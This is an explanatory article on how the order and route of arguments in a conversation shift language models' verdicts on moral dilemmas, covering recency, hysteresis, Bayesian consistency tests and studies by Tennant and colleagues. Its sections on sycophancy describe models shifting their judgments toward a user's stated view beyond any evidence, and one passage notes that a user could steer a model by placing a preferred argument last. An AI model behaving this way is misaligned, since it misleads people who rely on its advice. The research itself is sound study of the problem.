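# Order and path dependence in multi-turn persuasion of language models

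## What order and path dependence are

A language model's answer to a moral question can depend on how the conversation reached the question, as well as on the arguments in it. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested models on moral dilemmas. For example, a person with little money needs many supplies for a charity event, and a dollar store sells them cheaply, but sweatshops make its goods. The argument for buying there is that the event will get what it needs. The argument against is that the purchase supports unethical labour. Suppose that a user gives a model the argument for buying and then the argument against, and the model advises against buying. In a second conversation, the user gives the same arguments in the opposite order, and the model advises buying. In the four models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini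 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro), switching the order reversed the verdict in 13 to 22% of cases.

The model's *final position* is the verdict, rating or set of answer probabilities it gives once the user has presented all the arguments. An *order effect* is a difference in final position that comes only from presenting the same items in a different sequence. In the example, the model sided with the later argument both times, which is *recency*, an order effect in which later items count for more. If it had sided with the earlier argument both times, the effect would be *primacy*. A single conversation cannot show either effect, because a model that advises against buying after reading the objection last may give that objection more weight wherever it appears.

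*Path dependence* is the wider term. It means that the model's final position depends on the route as well as on the arguments. The route includes the order of the arguments, their division into turns, any questions the user asks on the way, and the model's own replies. The user might put both arguments into one message, or send them separately and let the model answer in between. If the advice differs between those two conversations, the model is path dependent even though the arguments came in the same order. An order effect is the special case in which the experimenter varies only the sequence. Anyone would want an adviser's verdict to depend on which arguments it has received, in whatever sequence, and that alone is not path dependence.

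*Hysteresis* is another special case. Physicists use the word for the way iron stays magnetised after the magnetic field is removed. In a conversation, it means that a push still affects the model after the user withdraws it or someone answers it. For example, the user might insist for several messages that buying from the store is obviously fine, then take all of that back and ask again. The model's answer can be compared with its answer in a *clean context*, a conversation in which the user asks the same question without the earlier persuasion. After the retraction, the same arguments stand in both conversations, so if the model still leans further towards buying, the path the conversation took must explain the difference. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) illustrates this with the question of whether toads are frogs. The model first answers correctly that they are, then switches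 when the user insists that they are not. The user then asks it to ignore that preference, and it gives the wrong answer again.

### What happens inside a conversation

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the many numbers that developers fix in training. The weights do not change during a conversation, but the *context* does. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next reply. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's technical documentation for its Claude models, compares this text to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data. At each turn, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, including the new message. The model uses all of it to compute a reply, which then becomes part of the input for the next turn.

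By the time the user asks for a final verdict on the dollar store, the model is reading its own earlier advice along with the arguments. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes "context pollution", in which errors and stylistic habits in a model's replies spread into later replies. A moral position can persist in a similar way. The *commitment effect* is a model's tendency to keep to a position because the context shows that position as its own. When the arguments arrive in separate messages, reversing them changes what the model writes after the first one, so the order may affect the final position partly through that reply, not just directly.

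Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and products differ in whether they keep it in the context for later turns. By default, Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning for Claude Opus 4.5, later Opus models and the Claude Fable models, but removes it for older Opus models. An older and a newer Opus model can therefore work from different histories after conversations that look identical to the user.

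Here, "changing its mind" means only that a model produces a different output from a different text. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) define a belief shift as the change from p(y | x), the probability of reply y to question x, to p(y | x, c), the probability of the same reply after context c has accumulated. The two orders of the dollar-store arguments are two values of c, and the computation doesn't guarantee that they lead to the same y. As Shnaidman notes, earlier text inherently has some influence on later predictions in such models. The interesting questions are which differences in the text change the answer, and how far they change it beyond the variation between runs of an identical conversation.

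A new conversation normally starts from the same weights with none of the earlier text. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* describes an exception, in which Claude writes notes in one conversation and the software inserts them at the start of the next, so a stated preference can carry over. It also describes compaction, in which a summary replaces the history of a conversation that has grown too long. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) covers research systems that update their weights during use.

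### Sycophancy

A model's position can also move through *sycophancy*, which is moving towards a user's view because the user holds it. A patient who changes their mind on hearing a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic, because the diagnosis is evidence. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) therefore counts only the agreement that goes beyond any new evidence the user has supplied. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a reply as sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the reply moves towards it, and in doing so the model loses some independence of judgment or fails to make a correction it should have made. Neither warmth alone nor genuine agreement qualifies. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) makes a related distinction between substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgment shifts, and social sycophancy, where the model praises or validates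 the user but its judgment may not change. Only substantive sycophancy is relevant to final positions.

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that training on human approval teaches models to seek it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, think this gives the user too large a role. They gave two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) factual questions together with a claim that supported a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. A user's bare assertion swayed the models more than a neutral third party's did, but a source that looked reliable swayed them far more than either. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is ordinary updating on the context, except that models give too much weight to an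 unsupported assertion.

Order effects and sycophancy are easy to confuse, because a user who gives the argument for buying last may seem to want to buy. Tennant and colleagues raise this possibility, and in addition to reversing the arguments, they ran conversations in which the user states a view outright. The stated view moved the final judgments of the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro by 2 to 6.5% of the scale on average, and had no significant effect on Claude Opus 4.6. Tennant and colleagues call it "moral deliberative sycophancy" when a model fits both its verdict and its justification to the user's view.

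Some newer models defer much less, at least on factual claims. Botas and colleagues devised a score that measures how far the belief expressed in a model's reply moves relative to the user's. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored near zero in conversation and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28, meaning GLM-5.2's answers moved about 28% as far as the user's stance. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19 when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true.

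### How researchers read off a position

The simplest method is a forced choice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) shows a model two situations that people might think wrong and asks only for the number of the worse one. The answer is easy to score, but the model has no way to express indifference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare values in the abstract and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models chose one of those two answers in 48 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. Forced choice can therefore misrepresent the size of order effects. When a model is close to indifferent, a slight nudge is enough to change its answer, and a forced choice records this as a complete reversal. It can also miss a large shift in preference that doesn't change the answer.

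In forced-choice questions, the order and labels of the answer options can also sway a model. An experiment has to vary these independently of the order of the arguments. Researchers disagree about how forced choice distorts the results overall. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which survey answers looked nearly random after corrections for option order and labels, and another in which cultural patterns grew stronger once models could answer freely.

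Geng and colleagues asked models to give a verdict and rate their agreement from 0 to 100, before and after another model spent ten rounds trying to persuade them on moral dilemmas and safety questions. The two measures ranked the persuasive techniques differently. With GPT-5, appeals to values changed the fewest verdicts (60.8%) but moved the ratings furthest, by 35.6 points. Giving information changed the most verdicts (72.7%) and moved the ratings by 29.4 points.

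The probabilities of answer tokens provide a still finer measure. A token is a word or piece of a word, and before a model writes one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the options are labeled A to E, a researcher can read the probability of each letter and rescale the five numbers to sum to one. Shnaidman does this, and can therefore detect remaining effects of persuasion that are too small to change the model's answer. The method requires access to the probabilities. Shnaidman's seven models were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and small by current standards. The first token can also differ from the model's written answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that opens "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is A but the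 answer is C. *My Answer is C* (2024) found mismatches between first-token probabilities and written answers in the instruction-following models of its time.

Models usually answer requests for moral advice in paragraphs, so researchers use a second model to score the replies. Tennant and colleagues let the models write freely and had Gemini 3.1 Pro place each reply on a scale from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it), with nine marked points. Zero means balanced advice of the form "if this, do it; if that, don't", and 0.5 means doing most of the action or a weaker version of it. The scale can record intermediate advice that a forced choice would lose, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's recommendation, in one conversation about the dollar store, to buy the essentials and leave the rest. The judge's score matched the human raters' exactly in 86% of a validation sample, while the humans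 matched each other in 94%. Some recorded changes of position will therefore be grading errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded its own replies. Botas and colleagues guard against a single judge's quirks by using two models from different companies and discarding replies whose two scores differ by more than 0.2.

A judge can also grade what a model does. Geng and colleagues gave models tools, such as one that moves a ventilator from one patient to another, and had GPT-5-mini infer each model's stance from its choice. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated verdict in 24.9% of cases and its behaviour in 40.0%. None of these methods measures a belief behind the output, if there is one, and Geng and colleagues note that what a model states need not match what it internally represents.

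### Why moral dilemmas suit this research, and where they fall short

A factual question has an answer key, so a researcher can check whether persuasion made a model more or less accurate. Reasonable people disagree about cases like the dollar store, so Tennant and colleagues instead compare a model's verdict with its own verdict on the same case in another arrangement. They call this approach "values-agnostic". Their analogy is a model that answers 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 3 = 5, which is clearly wrong even if nobody reads its working. The analogy is slightly too strong, because the two sums cannot both be right, whereas both courses of action in a close dilemma may be permissible. A reversal still shows that the arguments alone did not settle the verdict.

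The test also works only if the reordering leaves the dilemma unchanged. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes changes in presentation, which should not alter a verdict, from added considerations, which may justify a new one. In an example from Tennant and colleagues, someone on the way to meet a friend for coffee learns that their child has had a medical emergency, which justifies breaking the promise to meet. *Responsiveness to reasons* means changing position when relevant considerations change, and only then. Self-contained arguments can be reordered without changing the considerations, but a rebuttal cannot always be, because it may make little sense before the argument it answers.

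A model can also be consistent without being useful. One that advised against every action would pass every order test but be useless as an adviser. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) documents a less extreme case, in which a model was trained with rewards for moral arguments, judged by the model's own standards. The training reduced how often swapping the answer options flipped the model's verdict, from 14.3% to 6.6%. But when the user described a conflict, the model sided with the party telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing more often (7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%).

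Human moral judgments also shift with the order of scenarios, so people don't meet the standard of perfect invariance. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?*, it is still unsettled whether these effects are larger in language models than in humans.

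## How dependence on order is measured

An order effect is a departure from what a reasoner unaffected by order would do, so measuring one starts with describing that reasoner. The usual description uses Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives. Each piece of evidence has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The reasoner multiplies the odds of the claim by each ratio in turn, and the final odds are the same in any order. For example, a claim might start at even odds, 1 to 1, and meet one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3, which supports it, and another with a ratio of 1/2, which counts against it. If the supporting evidence comes first, the odds rise to 3 to 1 (a probability of 75%) and then fall to 1.5 to 1 (60%). If it comes second, the odds fall to 1 to 2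 (33%) and then rise to 1.5 to 1 (60%).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

The order of the numbers in a sum does not affect the total. Researchers often express these quantities in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm. The two pieces of evidence above contribute +4.8 and −3.0 decibans, for a total of +1.8.

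The calculation assumes that each ratio is fixed, whatever came before. That assumption fails when two witnesses copied their stories from each other, because whichever speaks second adds little. A careful Bayesian lowers the second witness's ratio to allow for what the first said, and so still reaches the same belief in either order. Order matters only when it is itself informative, for example when a speaker is known to save the best point for last.

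The idea of adding up evidence carries over to moral questions, even though nobody can compute a likelihood ratio for the argument that a purchase supports sweatshops. If each consideration has a fixed weight and the verdict depends only on the total, the order doesn't affect the verdict, whatever the weights are.

### Testing whether evidence adds up

The most recent tests against this benchmark use factual questions. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models short summaries of biology experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true, such as that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. To test for order effects, they put one strongly supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and kept the other nine items, all neutral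 filler, in the same order. They then took the model's probability estimate when the result came first and subtracted its average estimate for the three later positions.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was −0.03 decibans, indistinguishable from zero. For Claude Opus 5, it was −0.27, a slight recency effect. Qwen3, an open-weight model, showed a primacy effect of +0.69 when it answered at once and +0.20 when it reasoned first. These effects are small, because at even odds 0.27 decibans changes the probability by about 1.5 percentage points and 0.69 changes it by about four. But the filler was neutral, so the test never included two strong items that point in opposite directions.

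A second test did use conflicting evidence. Igoe and colleagues built a mirror image of a supporting result by reversing the direction of its effect, then showed the model each result alone and both together. If weights of evidence add, the shift produced by the pair equals the sum of the two separate shifts. The difference was 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5, and 7.54 for Qwen3 without reasoning. These figures leave out order effects because they average the results from showing the pair in both orders. Neither passing nor failing this test therefore shows whether order affects a model. For example, a model that favours whichever result came last could still pass.

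Accuracy is also separate from order dependence. Igoe and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3 on their task, and the version with the best forecasts also had the largest bias towards the first position of any model they tested, at 1.01 decibans.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) fits the belief updates of nine models with a formula that multiplies a model's existing log-odds by a constant, then adds a term for the new evidence. Additive Bayesian updating requires a constant of 1, and a lower value means the model discounts its prior belief. On arithmetic questions, the constant was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models, and it was higher when a user suggested an answer than when a software tool returned the same value.

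Those figures describe a single update. If the same discount applied at every step, it would weaken the earliest evidence most, producing a recency effect. With a constant of 0.5 and the ratios of 3 and 1/2 from above, a reasoner who starts at even odds ends at 46% if the supporting evidence comes first and 68% if it comes last.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

Statisticians call a sequence of data *exchangeable* if every rearrangement of it is equally probable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate this with a company's trial of a headache drug. The company records which patients are free of symptoms after four hours, and the order in which it sees them has no bearing on whether the drug works. A language model given the list of results should therefore make the same prediction for the next patient whatever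 the order of the list. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a system that treats data as exchangeable behaves, under mild conditions, exactly as if it were doing Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity, such as the drug's success rate.

Fifty patients can be arranged in about 3 × 10^64 orders, which is too many to check. Falck and colleagues therefore test a consequence of exchangeability called the *martingale property*, which says that a reasoner's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after learning more. For example, someone at 60% who thinks the next message is equally likely to move them to 80% or to 40% has this property. If they instead expected the message to leave them at 70% on average, they would violate it, and should already be at 70%.

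In this test, a language model reads some real patients' outcomes and then generates further patients one at a time. The generated patients add no information, so the model's predictions, averaged over many repetitions, should stay the same. A drift proves that the model doesn't treat the data as exchangeable, but a model may also fail to do so without drifting.

That study tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now of historical interest. After seeing 50 real yes-or-no outcomes, most of the models showed no drift while inventing 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they drifted more often while inventing 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 departed clearly from the standard. Falck and colleagues call the drift "introspective hallucinations" because a model changes its prediction by querying itself. They also concede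 that long runs are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of lapsing at each step has a 63% chance of at least one lapse in 100 steps, even if it is Bayesian the rest of the time, so they based their conclusions mainly on short runs.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the same idea to reasoning in ordinary language, including reasoning about values. A judge model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly each stage of a model's reasoning supported a position, from 0 to 1. The score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in belief from the belief the model started with:

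change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

M measures how strongly a model's starting belief predicts the next change in that belief. For a Bayesian, M is zero, because the starting belief does not predict the direction of the next change. If M is 0.1 and a model starts at 0.3 on one question and 0.8 on another, a step of reasoning moves the two beliefs another 0.05 apart on average. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

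The tests covered GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models, with three system prompts and three kinds of question. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on contested opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post a view and invite others to argue against it. An instruction to think critically reduced M on the forecasting questions but not on the opinions.

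A positive M may also have a harmless cause, in which a model starts too cautiously, near the middle, and then reasons its way to the confidence it should have had from the start. The forecasting results are evidence against this explanation, because the combinations with scores further from zero predicted events less accurately. The ChangeMyView questions have no answer key, so this explanation is harder to rule out for questions about values, where the effect was larger.

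Falck and colleagues and He and colleagues both examine a model's beliefs after more of its own text has been added to the context. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) also compare beliefs before and after the context is extended. Because a model may look inconsistent on an ordinary quiz only because it can't solve the problem, they wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also led to more logical failures.

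### Near-Bayesian on average, but not in each order

A failed martingale test shows that a model isn't exactly Bayesian, but not how much the failure costs. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure the cost with a standard penalty for forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability q to what actually happened pays −log q, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. The *regret* is how much more a model pays, on average, than a Bayesian would. When a set of examples has no natural order and someone has to pick one, the regret splits exactly into two parts:

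average regret of a single order = regret of the averaged prediction + cost of picking one order

The averaged prediction is the mean of the model's probabilities across the orders. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if the order doesn't change the prediction.

As an invented example, suppose the Bayesian answer is 60%, and a model answers 70% with the examples in one order and 50% in the other. Its average prediction is right, so that average has no regret. But the prediction in each order is wrong, and the average regret of the two is about 0.03 bits. Such a model is Bayesian in expectation (averaged over orders) but not in realization (in the one order a user happens to choose).

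Chlon and colleagues found something close to this when Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, two small open-weight models, predicted the next symbol in a random sequence. After 256 symbols from a two-symbol source, the smaller model's regret was about 0.020 bits with a single order and 0.002 bits when its predictions were averaged across orders. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the probability of the correct answer varied with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points when the eight worked examples in the prompt were shuffled. Averaging did little to improve accuracy, because most of the mistakes didn't depend on the order. Of 359 questions that the averaged prediction got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order sampled.

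The same paper attributes the order sensitivity to *positional encoding*, the part of the network's input that marks each token's position. Small networks trained without it gave the same predictions in every order, to within rounding error, while networks with any of four standard encodings did not. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each example cut the variation between orders about 21-fold on a task where order was irrelevant. On a task where only the first example mattered, the same change raised the model's average penalty from 0.12 to 0.66. Developers therefore can't just remove the encoding, since a model needs position information to match a rebuttal to the argument it answers.

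Falck and colleagues and Chlon and colleagues agree that language models fail exact exchangeability but differ over whether that matters in practice. A company that makes thousands of forecasts can reasonably care about the average penalty, which is small in these experiments. Someone who asks for moral advice once gets one verdict from one order, and averaging over other orders helps only if the software actually runs those conversations and combines the answers. Measuring the penalty also requires a correct probability to compare with, which a moral dilemma doesn't have. Finally, Chlon and colleagues average only over orders that preserve the task, which is easy with coin flips but not always possible with arguments and rebuttals.

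### The belief-adjustment model

The Bayesian standard can show that order has an effect but doesn't describe its shape. For that, researchers can borrow a formula from psychology, the belief-adjustment model that Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992 to describe how people revise their opinions. In a simple form, it is:

s_k = s_(k−1) + w_k (x_k − s_(k−1))

Here s_k is the reasoner's position after argument k, on a scale from 0 to 100, and x_k is the position that the argument supports. The weight w_k is the fraction of the distance to x_k that the reasoner moves. With a weight of 0.4, a reasoner at 50 who hears an argument for 100 moves 40% of the way there, to 70.

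Now suppose the second argument supports 0. With the same weight, the reasoner moves 40% of the way from 70 to 0 and ends at 42. In the opposite order, the position falls from 50 to 30 and then rises to 58. Both times the reasoner ends closer to the side the later argument supports, so a constant weight produces recency. This happens because the second update dilutes the effect of the first argument.

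If the weight falls from 0.4 for the first argument to 0.2 for the second, the reasoner ends at 56 when the argument for 100 comes first and at 44 when it comes second. The earlier argument has more influence, which is called primacy. If the second weight is instead 2/7, or about 0.29, both orders end at 50 and the effect disappears.

Order doesn't matter when both arguments have equal shares in the reasoner's final position. The second argument has a share of w_2, and the first has a share of w_1(1 − w_2), because the second step shrinks it. Setting the two equal gives w_2 = w_1/(1 + w_1). A reasoner who starts with a weight of 2/5 must therefore follow it with 2/7, then 2/9, and so on, giving each new argument less weight than the one before.

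| Weights | Argument for 100 first | Argument for 0 first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, then 0.4 | 42 | 58 | Recency |
| 0.4, then 0.2 | 56 | 44 | Primacy |
| 0.4, then 2/7 | 50 | 50 | No order effect |

With a constant weight w, the gap between the two final positions is w² times the distance between the points the arguments support. In the example, this is 0.16 × 100 = 16. Arguments that support 75 and 25 would leave a gap of 8.

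The formula also predicts that the order of arguments on the same side doesn't affect the final belief, provided that each argument's weight doesn't depend on its place in the sequence. Suppose that two arguments both support 100, and that the stronger has a weight of 0.4 and the weaker 0.2. The reasoner ends at 76 either way, passing through 70 if the stronger argument comes first and 60 if the weaker one does. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), a study of how accountants weigh evidence, uses an earlier version of Hogarth and Einhorn's model to derive the same prediction for evidence that is all positive or all negative.

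Experiments with people support the model's account of mixed evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports a recency effect when items of evidence conflict, and a larger effect when the items are further apart. The effect persisted even after training meant to help participants understand the task.

For a language model, the formula summarises behaviour rather than describing a mechanism. A person in these experiments carries an opinion from one item to the next, but a language model rereads the conversation, and the number s_(k−1) need not exist anywhere unless the model has written it down. Asking for a rating after each argument puts that number into the context, which changes the conversation being studied. It is safer to copy the conversation at each stage, ask for the rating in the copy, and continue the original without the question.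 The weights estimated from these ratings show whether a model's recency effect comes from shifting too far in response to late arguments or too little in response to early ones.

### Designing the experiment

The opposing arguments in an experiment need to be about equally strong. If the argument against buying from the dollar store is much stronger than the argument for it, the model will advise against buying in both orders, and the experiment will miss any order effect. Igoe and colleagues could match their evidence by reversing the sign of a measurement, but this doesn't work for moral arguments. An experimenter has to present each argument alone in a clean context, measure how far it moves the model, and pair arguments that move it about equally far in opposite directions. The paired arguments should also be similar in length and detail.

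Experimenters must show the model the arguments in every order, or in a sample of orders when the set is long. Two arguments have two orders, three have six, four have 24 and five have 120. The choice of which positions to compare also matters. Igoe and colleagues found that one of their trained models gave extra weight to both the first and the last position in the list, so comparing only those two would have shown no effect of order.

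Options, like arguments, need to be presented in both orders. *Do large language models rank moral values?* does this with each pair of wrongs, so that a preference for the first option doesn't bias the ranking of values. To measure that preference, a researcher has to compare the results from the two orders instead of pooling them.

To account for the influence of the model's own replies between messages, Tennant and colleagues vary both the order of two arguments and whether they arrive in the same message. Half of their conversations present both arguments in the opening message, and the other half leave the second argument for a follow-up message. Both formats appear in both orders. If order matters only in the second format, the division into turns is responsible. The researchers also control for rigidity by adding new information after the model has given its advice. In one example,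 the model has advised someone to expose unethical practices at a resort, and the user then mentions having no WiFi and leaving in two hours. A sensible adviser should take that into account but ignore a remark about the weather.

### Noise

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same conversation can end in different verdicts on different runs. The *flip rate* is the share of cases in which the verdict changes sides between two presentations of the same material. The *noise floor* is the flip rate between two runs of an identical conversation. (The measure of hysteresis needs a floor as well, with a clean context as the comparison.)

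The noise floor can be high. If a model recommends buying on 90% of runs, the chance that exactly one of two runs recommends it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. An experimenter who ran each order once would therefore record a flip rate of 18% even if order had no effect.

Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate corrects for random variation, but it leaves the square of the shift in probability, so a large shift can look small. Let p be the probability of a "buy" verdict in one order and q the probability in the other. The flip rate between the orders is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), the average noise floor of the two orders is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), and the difference is (p − q)². If reversing the arguments lowers the probability of "buy" from 90% to 70%, the flip rate is 34% and the floor is 30%, so a shift of 20 percentage points adds only 4 points to the flip rate. With enough repeated runs, researchers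 can compare p with q directly.

Tennant and colleagues ran no such repeats. They used one random seed per model because more would have cost too much, and they set the temperature to 0, where a model always takes the most probable next token. They note that commercial models aren't fully deterministic even at that setting. Some of the 13 to 22% of verdicts that reversed with the order must therefore be noise. Temperature 0 probably keeps that share small, but measuring it would require repeated runs.

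### Direction and size

A flip can go toward recency or primacy. *Net recency* is the share of all cases with recency flips minus the share with primacy flips. The table gives invented results for three models, each tested on 1,000 dilemmas in both orders.

| Invented model | Recency flips | Primacy flips | Flip rate | Noise floor | Net recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 90 | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
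| B | 110 | 90 | 20% | 4% | 2 points |
| C | 190 | 10 | 20% | 4% | 18 points |

All three models have a flip rate of 20%, but only C has a substantial bias towards the later argument. A and B each split 110 to 90, and 200 coin tosses often give a split at least that uneven. Model A's flips are mostly noise, and it would change its verdict nearly as often if the user repeated the conversation word for word. Model B responds to order, but in opposite directions on different dilemmas, so the effects nearly cancel. A user could exploit C by always putting the preferred argument last, but to exploit B they would need to know which order works for each dilemma.

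A flip rate alone does not show the direction of the flips, which can be very lopsided in practice. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports 4,026 changes of verdict about personal conflicts after changes to the test procedure, such as moving the instructions. The arguments kept their order, so these are not order effects in the sense used here, but order effects can be counted by direction in the same way. In 1,715 cases the model went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, more than four times the 395 cases that went the other way. The remaining changes, nearly half, did not affect whether the narrator was blamed.

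Studies need to report the size of the shift separately from the flip rate, because whether a verdict flips depends heavily on where the model starts. In the belief-adjustment model with a constant weight of 0.4, a reasoner who starts at 50 ends at 42 or 58, depending on the order of the arguments. One who starts at 80 ends at 53 or 69. The order effect is 16 points in both cases, but only the first reasoner's verdict flips, because only those two endpoints fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. A set of close dilemmas will therefore yield a higher flip rate than a set of easy ones, even if the model is equally sensitive to order in both. This makes flip rates hard to compare between studies that use different dilemmas.

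Researchers can average the shifts in two ways. If they count a shift towards the later argument as positive and a shift towards the earlier one as negative, the average shows the overall bias, but opposite effects cancel, as they do for model B. If they ignore the signs, nothing cancels, but random variation between runs pushes the average up, so this average needs its own noise floor.

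## Arguments for and against, given in either order

The main evidence on the order of moral arguments comes from Tennant and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind. They took 200 dilemmas from an existing test of moral reasoning. Half are everyday problems like the dollar-store case, and half are higher-stakes choices an AI agent might face. Each dilemma has one consideration in favour of an action and one against it.

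The user's lines followed a script, and the model replied freely. In the one-message version, the user described the situation and gave both considerations at once. In the two-message version, the user gave one consideration, received a reply and then gave the other. Every conversation ended with the user asking "So what do I do?", and the judge model rated the answer from −1 to 1.

The researchers combined the two orders and the two versions with other variations. The user supported the action, opposed it, or expressed no view. After the two considerations, the user either went straight to the final question or first made one more remark, relevant or irrelevant, in ordinary type or in capitals. With four models, that makes 200 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 48,000 conversations, or 12,000 per model. The published flip rates pool all these variations, and only one conversation in fifteen contained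 just the two considerations.

### One conversation

In an example from the appendix, a guest at a tropical resort has discovered "certain facts" about how the management operates and asks Claude Opus 4.6 whether to expose its unethical practices. The first message gives only the argument against doing so, which is that the guest is on holiday and could go on enjoying it. Claude calls this argument weak. It advises the guest to document the practices, judge how serious they are and report them to a suitable authority, and it asks for details.

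The second message gives the argument for acting, which is that the management is exploiting local people and destroying the environment for profit. Claude now tells the guest to act and lists labour authorities, environmental organisations and journalists to contact.

The user then adds a relevant new constraint. The guest leaves in two hours, cannot send anything from the island, and must pass armed guards who search every device. The user asks if it wouldn't be best to delete everything and drop the idea. Claude agrees that safety comes first but rejects the conclusion, because the guest can memorise the details and report them from home. In reply to the final question, it sets out a plan for this.

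The two considerations in this example are far from equal, since few people would think a pleasant holiday outweighs exploiting workers. Uneven pairs like this lower the flip rate. Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas without an obvious answer but did not measure the strength of each consideration separately. Evenly matched pairs might therefore show more reversals.

The example also shows that a consideration can include facts as well as a reason. Claude did not know what the management had done until the second message. In the opposite order, it would have known from the start, and that knowledge alone would have changed its first reply. By the final question, however, the user has supplied the same facts either way, so a difference in the verdict is still an effect of the order of the messages.

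### Recency across messages, but not within one

Tennant and colleagues estimated the effects separately for each model with an ordinal regression, a method for ratings that have an order but no fixed spacing. They compared conversations about the same dilemma to estimate how much a change in the conversation raises the odds of a higher rating (one more in favour of the action). The table converts their estimates into factors that multiply these odds, so 1 means no effect.

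| Model | Argument in favour comes last instead of first, one message | Argument in favour comes last instead of first, two messages | User favours the action instead of opposing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.02 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.04 | 1.64 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 1.02 |

Multiplying the odds by 1.66 would raise an even chance of recommending the action to 62%. The order effect is statistically significant for all four models when the arguments come in two messages, but for none when they come in one.

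Reversals within a single message can occur even when the average effect is near zero, because reversals in opposite directions cancel. The flip rate of 13 to 22% includes reversals in both directions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 22.3%.

Giving the arguments in two messages instead of one changed the verdict in 10 to 24% of cases. When the objection came last, all four models gave lower ratings if it had its own message. When the argument in favour came last, a separate message raised the ratings given by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, but made no significant difference to those given by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's recency effect therefore comes almost entirely from late objections.

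Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar asymmetry when the user added a relevant new consideration. In the everyday dilemmas, such considerations moved the models' average ratings by up to 0.66 points, and Claude's by up to 0.4. In the dilemmas for AI agents, considerations favouring action moved Claude only 0.15 points towards acting, though it still responded to reasons against. A user would therefore find it easier to talk Claude out of an action than into one.

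Irrelevant remarks, such as a comment on the weather, moved each model's average rating by less than 0.03 points, and capital letters made no difference. The models evidently distinguished relevant remarks from irrelevant ones, but the order of the relevant ones still affected their advice.

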